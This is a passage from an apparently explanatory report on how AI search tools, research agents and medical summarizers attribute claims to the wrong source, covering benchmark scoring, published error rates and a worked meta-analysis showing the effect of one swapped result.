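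In one question, the listed evidence is a table of results, but a text passage repeats the values needed for the answer. GPT-4.1 cited both. If only the table counts as valid evidence, one of the two citations is correct, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. F1 rises to 1 when the passage is also accepted.

Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on MMDocRAG in this way. Of the citations the benchmark had counted as wrong, 11.4% were exact copies of a required fact. Rescoring reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs among the 65 strongest systems. Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited many passages, because they were more likely to include the listed one.

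Searching elsewhere for the answer's key words and numbers is a poor way to find copies of a fact. Only 21% of the matches were valid, because the same number can mean different things. Yuan and colleagues recommend listing every passage that establishes each fact and accepting any of them.

Redundancy can also affect which questions a benchmark includes. To identify crucial evidence for CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues hid one element at a time and checked whether a model could still answer. If two elements state the same fact, the model can answer when either is hidden, so neither counts as crucial, and questions with no crucial evidence were dropped. Yuan and colleagues found that DocAttriBench, which also relies on hiding elements, had kept 68% of the single-page questions whose evidence had no copies but only 37% of those whose evidence did. They did not audit CiteVQA, but it may also contain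 too few questions with redundant evidence. Its relevance grade does, however, credit a valid copy.

### Building a test set by swapping citations

Since few benchmarks label wrong-source claims, an evaluator may want to make some. The simplest way is to take correct citations and swap them:

1. Collect sentences from documents on one subject, and have people confirm that each cited source supports its sentence.
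2. Replace each citation with one to another document in the collection. If the sentence names its source, change the name too.
3. Have someone check that the new source does not support the sentence, and discard the example if it does.
4. Keep some of the original sentences unchanged, and add some invented claims with real citations.

The third step keeps valid citations from being counted as errors when more than one source supports the same claim. The fourth shows whether a checker can tell a swapped citation from a correct one and from a fabrication. Leaving the old name in place in step 2 would make the test too easy, because "Trial A found" next to a citation of trial B reveals the error.

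The replacement should be easy to confuse with the original, since citing a paper on bridge design in a summary of drug trials would be an obvious error. Ding and colleagues made a harder test by mixing an answer's source passages with five from other questions, chosen because they shared many words with the sentence. A scorer based on shared words ranked one of the wrong passages first 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for one that compared meanings. A test set built from the three blood-pressure trials would be similarly hard because their reports use much the same vocabulary.

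Swapping whole citations does not produce claims in which only a number comes from the wrong source. The evaluator can create these by exchanging the blood pressure reductions in "In 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg" and "In patients over 75, the drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg". No single report supports either new sentence, so they need their own label.

If the set is also used to train a checker, the training and test examples should come from different documents. Choi and colleagues did this for their citation test by ensuring that no citing or cited paper appeared in both parts. Artificial errors may still differ from those systems make. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested verifiers on both simulated errors and real answers from a search engine, and cautions that its simulated and repurposed training data "still has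 gaps from the real scenario".

The proportion of errors is also unrealistic. Suppose a checker flags 90% of wrong citations and 5% of correct ones. On a test set in which half the citations are wrong, about 95% of its flags are correct. In a report where only 5% of the citations are wrong, it correctly flags 4.5% of all citations and wrongly flags 4.75%, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

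## How often AI summarizers, search tools and research assistants get the source wrong

AI tools often cite sources that don't support what they write, though the rate varies widely with the tool and the test. In one study, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. In another, 83% of GPT-5.4's citations failed when it could use its tools up to 150 times. Few researchers checked whether a failed claim came from another source the system had. *Beyond fabrication* did, but only for papers written by AI research agents. The studies in this section don't establish how often the search engines, news assistants and summarizers that most people use attribute claims to the wrong source. Some give an upper limit, while others use scoring that lets wrong-source claims pass. All of them tested models released before the summer of 2026, so the newest systems may do better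 or worse.

### Answers written by search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four early search engines that wrote answers with citations, putting 1,450 questions to each in February and March 2023. The questions came from sources such as past Google searches, a Reddit forum and the entrance exam of an Oxford college. Thirty-four annotators then used the AIS standard to compare the answers with the cited pages.

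On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). A citation to a page that supported only part of a sentence counted towards precision if the cited pages together supported the whole sentence and no single page did. The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
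|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Recall is a poor measure of wrong-source errors because it also counts sentences without citations as failures. Missing citations explain much of YouChat's recall score. Precision is more informative. By that measure, about one in four citations failed, so at most roughly a quarter pointed to the wrong source.

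The real number of misattributed claims must be lower, because claims that distorted the right source also counted as failures. In one answer, an engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page. The page was about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The claim looks like a garbled version of the right source, but it counted the same as one taken from a different page.

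The engines with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, close to the minimum of −1. The four engines' averages in the table give the same figure, so it seems to rest on four data points. It describes these engines as they were in 2023 and doesn't show that an individual engine's more useful-looking answers had worse citations.

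They attribute this to some engines copying more closely from the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its answer was of little use even though its citations were accurate.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, now reach far more people than those engines did. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported, and the widely repeated figure of one in nine comes from this result.

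Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, appeared on none of the cited pages. For example, one overview included the claim that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket site that no cited page mentioned. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, such as the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the plan was to loop around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted.

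The checker compared each claim with *all* the pages the overview cited, typically about eight. Suppose trial A found a 12 mmHg fall in blood pressure, but an overview linked that result to trial B. The claim would still pass if the overview cited trial A anywhere. A misattributed claim could fail only if the overview didn't cite the right page or if the wording named the wrong source. So the 11% leaves out most misplaced links, and a reader who clicks the link beside a claim may find support less than 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues' method would have caught those errors because their annotators checked each citation separately.

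Other features of the study raise the figure. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Some claims also wrongly failed because the weather forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. This was the main reason only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category passed.

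The checker seems reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and, after settling their differences, disagreed with two, both of which were too lenient. Xu and colleagues also found that an overview's claims were no more likely to match pages from more credible sites, so choosing more credible sources would not solve the problem.

A second test of AI Overviews produced a much higher rate of unsupported claims. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran it at the request of the *New York Times* and found that the cited sources supported only 67% of claims. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. Oumi also compared claims only with the exact passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim would fail if its support was elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that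 Google's model may have used such text. Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches and contains errors.

Oumi ran the test twice, first when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews and again after Google switched to Gemini 3. The answers became more accurate, but according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Both times, Oumi did not distinguish claims that came from a source other than the one linked from claims that had no source.

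### News assistants

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a simpler test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

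AI search tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, according to Fortune (2025). Government Technology gives error rates of 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

Like CiteME, this test measures whether a system can find a source, so we can learn little from it about what happens when a system writes a summary. The overall rate also combines different failures. A tool could fail by crediting the excerpt to a different article, which resembles wrong-source attribution, or by inventing a web address, which is fabrication. Some tools linked to a copy of the article on another site, which made the publisher wrong but not the text. Some publishers also blocked the tools' web crawlers, so a tool may not have had access to the right article.

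The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC evaluated complete answers to questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributed largely to poor sourcing.

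Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes these problems as "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions", so the figure includes answers that named no source as well as those that named the wrong one. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC separates invented sources, inaccurate claims about sourcing, and wrong credit for syndicated articles, but the 31% figure doesn't show how common each is. It also can't be compared directly with the 11% of claims in AI Overviews, because it is a share of answers, and one serious mistake among many good citations is enough for an answer to count.

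The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The broadcasters hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the figures from October 2025.

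### Summaries of a fixed set of documents

Researchers can trace a claim to its source much more easily when they supply the documents themselves, because they know everything the system could have used. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) reused the artificial news articles and conversations from *Summary of a Haystack*, in which the findings in each document are known. They gave five models groups of two to ten documents and asked for a list of points about a subtopic. In a second version, they asked only for points that more than one document made.

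One study reported that up to 75% of the content in AI summaries was "hallucinated", but it counted any point that didn't match a known finding on the subtopic, even if the point was true of the documents. A point could count as hallucinated because it was vague or about a different subtopic, for example. The researchers read more than 700 points from two-document summaries to see what had gone wrong, and found that outright fabrication accounted for at most 9% of any model's errors on news articles.

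When the models were asked for points the documents shared, their error rate was about 10 percentage points higher for news and 4 for conversations than with the ordinary request. In the news summaries, 59% to 67% of all errors, depending on the model, were points taken from one document and presented as shared.

This is the same error as crediting "the trials" with trial C's 8% rate of dizziness. The summaries had no citations, so nobody could count incorrect citations, but Belem and colleagues still come closer than the other studies here to separating this kind of error from invention. They report it as a share of errors, so its share of all points is unknown. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old now.

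Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize subtopics that none of the documents discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing to summarize. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 did best and correctly declined in 71% of the news cases.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) used real documents to test ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a task that a reporter might have. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites passages from them. The researchers collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT couldn't take more than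 100.

One of the researchers read every answer sentence by sentence and found at least one error in 12 of the 40 answers. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper is inconsistent about which of the first two gave 10 answers and which gave 15, but the rate is 40% either way. With one annotator, one topic and so few answers, the numbers are only a rough indication, as Hagar and colleagues say.

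Hagar and colleagues found that the tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often the tools lost track of who had said something, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing was presented as a fact about the dangers of TikTok. The researchers call this "attribution drift", which this report classes as distortion. The tools also described documents in ways the text didn't justify, such as calling an article "written for a general audience".

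At least one of the serious errors might have been a wrong-source attribution. ChatGPT described the possible ban as a response by American lawmakers to Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. ChatGPT had at least nine other documents to work from, and 99 in some runs, but Hagar and colleagues do not report whether any of those documents contained this claim.

### Reports by research agents

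Deep research systems cite many more pages than a search engine does, and some of the addresses don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked the links in reports that ten systems wrote for *DeepResearch Bench*, a benchmark of 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so the pages probably never existed.

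Two deep research agents fabricated a combined 10.7% of their references, compared with 4.8% for eight models that used ordinary search. Nearly all of that difference came from Google's agent, which fabricated 13.3%. OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, less than most of the ordinary models. These rates do not measure whether the working links supported the claims they were cited for.

For *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, researchers at the consulting firm PwC gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write cited reports on questions from two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, using a language model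 to judge the last two.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
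| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For 12 of the 14 models, at least 94% of links worked, but the share of cited pages that supported the sentence ranged from 24% to 77%. GPT-5.4 nearly always cited a page about the right subject, yet the page supported the sentence less than half the time. Models could produce this pattern by mixing up similar sources, as in the example of the three blood-pressure trials, or by exaggerating what the right source says. The test counts both as the same failure.

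Some of these percentages are based on little data. Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions. The sample may also have been smaller than the 130 questions stated in the paper. Success rates such as 16.7% and 83.3% are impossible with 130 questions, but all the success rates would be possible with 30.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

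The most striking result in *Cited but Not Verified* comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers varied how many times an agent could use its tools before it had to finish the report. The figures show the share of citations that supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
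| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but that figure is in percentage points, averaged from a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 by 28%. At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the cited pages would not have noticed any decline.

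The direction of the effect is clear for both models, but its size is much less certain. More than half of the drop in GPT-5.4's score happened between 2 and 10 calls. The score changed little from there until 100 calls, then dropped another 20 points. The tables don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, which was probably small for reports written after only two calls.

The results of the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the main one, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. In the second, GPT-5.4 scored between 17% and 37% with limits of 70 to 150 calls. If the same model's score can differ by ten points or more with similar numbers of calls, the choice of questions or chance must matter a good deal.

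The scoring probably makes all the models look worse than they are, for several reasons.

**The judge may not have received the whole page.** For the topic test, it received only 5,000 characters of each page (roughly 800 words). The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the test of facts. If it did, a claim would fail whenever its support came later in the page. Claims citing long reports or court judgments would be especially likely to fail.

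**The program gave sentences without citations the next citation in the text.** Suppose an agent wrote "Trial A enrolled 400 adults. Trial B enrolled 60 patients over 75" and cited only trial B, at the end. The program would apply that citation to both sentences, and the first would fail even though the program, not the agent, had attributed it to the wrong source. The rule makes sense when a writer uses one citation for a whole passage, as AI models often do, but it penalises a model that leaves some sentences uncited.

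The judge tested each citation alone, so a sentence that needs two sources, such as "Trials A and B enrolled 460 people between them", would fail for both citations, although it would pass under citation recall.

The judge gave a failing score of 0 if the page contradicted the facts, if the page did not contain them, or if the judge couldn't tell. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand while adjusting the judge, but do not report how often they agreed with its decisions.

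These problems might also explain part of the decline that comes with more searching. An agent that has read 100 pages is likely to write a longer report with more sentences that combine sources, which score badly under this method. Finding out how much of the decline this explains would require rescoring the reports.

*Cited but Not Verified* suggests instead that a model drawing on more passages has to spread its attention more thinly, which makes it more likely to misattribute facts or conflate them across sources. The idea is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, since they compared each claim only with the page it cited.

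Checking each failed claim against the other pages the agents retrieved could settle the matter, if someone had kept every page. If conflation is the cause, the share of failed claims that match another page should rise with the number of tool calls. If the agents are inventing or exaggerating more, that share should stay level or fall. Because a larger pool of pages also produces more false matches, a fair test would need people to confirm the matches, or would need to compare each failed claim with the same number of pages regardless of how many tool calls were made.

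## Errors in AI-assisted literature reviews and medical evidence summaries

A literature review brings together similar studies. A review of a blood-pressure drug, for example, includes only trials that tested the drug in similar patients and measured the same outcomes. This makes the results comparable, but it also makes almost any number from one report look plausible in a sentence about another. An AI system that helps with a review can attribute one study's result to another when it identifies the papers, extracts their data or writes the synthesis.

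Trial names can add to the confusion. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarize the evidence for six treatments for multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and a related disease. For a combination of daratumumab and three other drugs, GPT-4's summary cited GEM-CESAR, which did not enroll newly diagnosed patients or test this combination. It also cited CASTOR, whose patients had already had other treatment, and omitted PERSEUS, a key trial of the combination in newly diagnosed patients. All three are real myeloma trials, but readers can't tell from their names who took part or what treatment they received.

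These models are old, but a newer one seems to have similar trouble. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) had the impression that references were less accurate when studies shared authors, journals or publication years, or had closely related titles, than when their titles and authors were distinctive. They did not measure the difference.

### Finding the papers

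PubMed, a database of medical research, gives each article an ID number called a PMID, which AI models often get wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews using web search. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Of the faulty references, 77% had a valid PMID that led to a different article, and only 0.6% were pure fabrications.

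Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but the test doesn't establish that. The reference may still give the right study's title, and the sentence may report that study correctly. In that case only the link is wrong, and a person can find the paper by searching for its title. But a program that fetches papers by PMID would download the wrong article and extract every value from the wrong study.

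Bernstein and colleagues found the same kind of error in ChatGPT-5. They turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, asked each one five times and collected 2,736 references. The PMID was wrong in 37% of them, sometimes by a single digit, and some titles combined parts of two papers' titles. Only 49% of references were correct in every detail, and the share a reader could rely on may be lower, because the researchers did not test whether the papers supported the answers.

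They classed 7.1% of the references as fabricated, a much higher rate than in the cardiology reviews, but that figure includes real studies that PubMed does not list. ChatGPT also may not have searched the web for every question. Fabrication rates still vary widely between systems. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical AI research systems and found rates from 2.9% to 36.8%.

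SourceCheckup, an earlier evaluation of medical answers, tested whether the cited sources supported the statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the evaluation found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models used retrieval. The paper adds that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, for example because the study involved a different population.

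AI systems also miss many of the papers they should find. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven deep research agents to find the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review. The table lists measurements of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a heart muscle protein. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the papers, GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison QA3, a literature search agent, found 29.5%. Paywalls may explain some of the missed papers, since 91% of the papers Edison cited were open access. When a system misses the right study, it may have only similar studies to write from.

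### Extracting the data

Romanov and colleagues also tested extraction separately. They gave 18 of the same papers, one at a time, to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with detailed instructions from an expert. Each model had to report two numbers describing how strongly calcium binds, along with the conditions of the measurement, such as the temperature and the form of the protein. The numbers were correct in at least 99% of cases. Another count in the paper gives 93% to 97%, probably because it includes measurements that a model missed. The models identified the form of the protein correctly in only 80.7% of cases.

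So the models usually found a real value but often misidentified what it measured. A similar error with a clinical trial would be to copy a number correctly from the placebo column and report it as the effect of the drug. The citation would lead to the right paper, and a checker who searched that paper for the number would find it. To catch the error, a checker has to treat each experiment or group of patients in the paper as a separate source. Some of the errors may have been of a different kind, since a model could also have found the right measurement but misinterpreted the description of the protein.

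A single run may also misrepresent a model's performance. Romanov and colleagues repeated every extraction five times and found that 19.2% of the items were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and no more than 80.2% in the other four.

### Writing the synthesis

A model that can extract data from one study at a time may still mix up the results when it writes about several. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a peripheral T-cell lymphoma guideline that experts were already revising. The guideline was last published in 2021 by Onkopedia, the guideline portal of cancer and blood specialists in German-speaking countries. The committee kept its drafts confidential, so no model could have copied them.

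In August 2025, two months before the new version came out, the researchers gave the 2021 text to OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both used their deep research modes to search the web for new evidence and propose updates with citations. Two specialists compared the proposals with the 30 substantive changes the committee had made. o4-mini-high scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%, with half credit for partial matches. A third clinician, who didn't know which model had written which proposal, gave similar scores.

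The researchers also looked for errors in the proposals. They found 62 in GPT's and 36 in Gemini's. GPT's break down like this:

| Type of error | What it covers | Errors by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Incorrect results, including one real trial's results credited to another | 15 |
| Hallucination | A study that does not exist | 12 |
| The other four types | Wrong authors or dates for a real study, overstated evidence, oversimplification, wrong regulatory status | 35 |

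Knauer and colleagues use "chimera" to mean crediting one trial's results to another. They report that GPT "extracted the wrong study data" 15 times, which suggests that many of these errors were chimeras. But the category could also include numbers misread from the right trial, so at most 15 were chimeras.

Each specific result in the proposals, such as a median survival time, was checked separately and counted as correct only if both the number and its clinical context matched the original study. Gemini got 20 of 23 right and GPT got 16 of 26. GPT's accuracy fell from 11 of 13 in the first half of its text to 5 of 13 in the second. If its ten errors had been scattered at random, a gap that wide between the halves would occur only about 4% of the time. However, this is one text by one model, so the decline may not be typical.

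The same models did much better with one study at a time. Given only the names of 80 landmark cancer studies and access to the web, GPT filled in 99.2% of the requested details correctly and Gemini 94.8%. Knauer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in combining sources, not in retrieving data. That fits the results, but the two tests differed in other ways. The extraction test included easy items such as the journal and the year, and nearly correct answers received half credit. It also used well-known studies, whereas for the guideline, the models had to find the relevant studies themselves. If the conclusion is right, extracting each study's results into a table before writing should prevent some of the errors.

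### Evidence about the wrong drug

An answer can also cite a real study and report its result accurately, but present it as evidence about a different drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines this error in RAG systems that answer clinical questions. The user asks about drug X, the search returns documents about drug Y, and the answer presents the evidence on drug Y as evidence about drug X.

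Suppose a doctor asks how well a newly approved blood-pressure drug works in older people. No trial has tested it in that group, so the search returns a trial of an established drug instead. The system writes "In patients over 75, blood pressure fell by 5 mmHg" and cites that trial. The doctor will assume the sentence is about the new drug.

This answer passes ordinary checks. The reference exists, the number is real, and a verifier that compares the sentence with trial B's report will find agreement. The sentence is wrong only as an answer to the doctor's question, which the verifier usually does not receive. If the evaluator first rewrites the sentence to say "the new drug", a careful verifier should reject it. Even then, the verifier has to detect that the name is wrong, and the models that classified VeriCite's errors were poor at recognising a wrong name or specific term.

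Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models while systematically varying the conditions. Under the conditions most likely to provoke the error, its rate ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. Models trained further on medical or biomedical text had rates as high as 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialization makes the problem worse. Because the researchers designed these conditions to be difficult, the rates do not predict how often the error occurs in ordinary use, but they show that the choice of model can change the risk about tenfold.

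Their test of a deployed RAG system is a better guide to ordinary use. The error occurred in 7.8% of the 740 drug-disease pairs tested, and the rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. This is probably because new drugs have few studies, so a search for one returns more documents about older drugs for the same disease. Doctors may also be most likely to look up new drugs, because they know them least well.

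The researchers then removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing one drug's evidence to another, but every remaining failure was a confabulation, meaning that the model made up evidence. Removing documents about other drugs would therefore not be enough to make a system safe. The system also has to be able to answer that it found no evidence about the drug.

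Caruzzo and colleagues propose also checking whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, this check found 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real errors. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. If it performed equally well on the 740 pairs, it would catch about 57 of the 58 errors and raise about two false alarms. But it would miss a result from trial A that was credited to trial B if both trials tested the same drug. For a review of several trials of one drug, the check would also need to cover the trial and the patients.

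### How human authors compare

Human authors have long made citation errors. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary", according to *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies that compared journal articles with the sources they cited. They estimated that 25.4% of citations contained errors (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%) and 11.9% contained major errors. The total error rate varied widely between studies, and the lowest was 6.7%.

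These figures aren't directly comparable with the 11.5% to 29.6% of faulty references in the AI-written cardiology reviews, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is about as accurate as people. The cardiology study checked whether references matched PubMed, while the human studies checked whether the source supported the claim, and a reference can pass either test and fail the other.

Comparing human and AI error rates can be unfair even when both studies test whether sources support the claims that cite them. Journal articles have usually been through peer review and editing, which gives human authors an advantage over an AI system's first draft. Some of the human studies count second-hand citations as errors, which raises the human rate, although such citations account for less than a sixth of the problems. The rates also depend on how strict the checker is and whether a study counts claims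 or references. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covers 46 studies and 32,000 quotations or references. It defines a quotation error as a reference that does not support the claim it is cited for, so the human figures, like most of the AI ones, don't separate wrong-source errors from other errors.

A fairer comparison has the same judges assess human and AI writing on the same subjects without knowing which is which. Skarlinski and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, did this with PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from scientific papers. They built a program called WikiCrow that asks PaperQA2 about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then combines the answers into an article with citations. They generated articles on 240 genes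 that already had substantial Wikipedia pages, and experts graded 375 statements drawn from both. The figures marked "about" follow from the ratios they report:

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with a citation that does not support them | 13.5% | about 25% |
| Statements without a citation | 3.5% | about 14% |
| Cited statements that the citation supports | 86.1% | 71.2% |

WikiCrow did clearly better than Wikipedia, though roughly one in seven of its cited statements still failed. "Superhuman" here means better than Wikipedia's volunteers, who may not be as careful as people who write systematic reviews. Each article was also about a single gene, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system can keep several similar trials apart. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) similarly used models with retrieval to synthesize scientific literature.

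People also connect the wrong pieces of information when they extract data. In the troponin study, answers from nearly all the models differed from the human reviewers' table in a few places, and the models' answers were correct. The table's errors included magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. Romanov and colleagues corrected the table before scoring the models, because otherwise some correct answers would have counted as AI errors.

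### How one swap can change a conclusion

Many medical reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Suppose trials A and B each gave half of their patients the blood-pressure drug and half a placebo, and that the falls of 12 and 5 mmHg are differences from placebo. Suppose patients' changes in blood pressure had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in both trials. The variance of the estimate from a trial with *n* patients is then 4 × 15² / *n*, which is 2.25 for trial A and 15 for trial B.

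The simplest method assumes that the drug has the same true effect in both trials and weights each result by 1 divided by its variance. Trial A gets 87% of the weight because it is much larger, and the estimate is 11.1 mmHg. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials, so it gives the smaller trial more weight and produces a wider interval when the results disagree. The table shows both, using the common DerSimonian–Laird method for the random-effects analysis:

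| Results entered | Same-effect estimate | Random-effects estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: A 12, B 5 | 11.1 | 9.4 (2.8 to 16.0) |
| A's result also entered for B: A 12, B 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 (9.3 to 14.7) |
| Results exchanged: A 5, B 12 | 5.9 | 7.6 (1.0 to 14.2) |

Exchanging the two results nearly halves the same-effect estimate, because the large trial now has the small effect. Entering trial A's result twice changes that estimate by less than 1 mmHg, but it makes the trials appear to agree perfectly and raises the lower end of the random-effects interval from 2.8 to 9.3 mmHg. If a guideline panel recommended only drugs whose interval lay entirely above 5 mmHg, that one wrong cell would lead it to recommend a drug it would otherwise have rejected. A reviewer who checked only a sample of the table could easily miss the error.

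The damage is greater for patients over 75, because only trial B covers them and no other trial can offset the error. A swap could also make the drug look worse. If the system attributed trial C's 8% rate of dizziness to trial B, the panel might advise against the drug in older patients for fear of falls, even though none of the three trials measured dizziness in that age group.

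## Why a language model attaches a claim to the wrong document

To cite trial A for a 12 mmHg fall in blood pressure, a language model has to keep that figure connected to trial A's report rather than trial B's as it writes the sentence, and then write the citation marker for trial A's report. If either step fails, the model can attribute a real finding to the wrong source.

Researchers have studied both steps by looking inside models, mostly small ones. They found that models mix up which fact goes with which name more often as the number of pairs grows. They also found that a model may cite a document because it shares words with a claim, whether or not it supports that claim. None of these studies traced a wrong citation in a current frontier model back to its cause, so explanations of those errors are still partly conjecture.

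### Keeping each fact with its document

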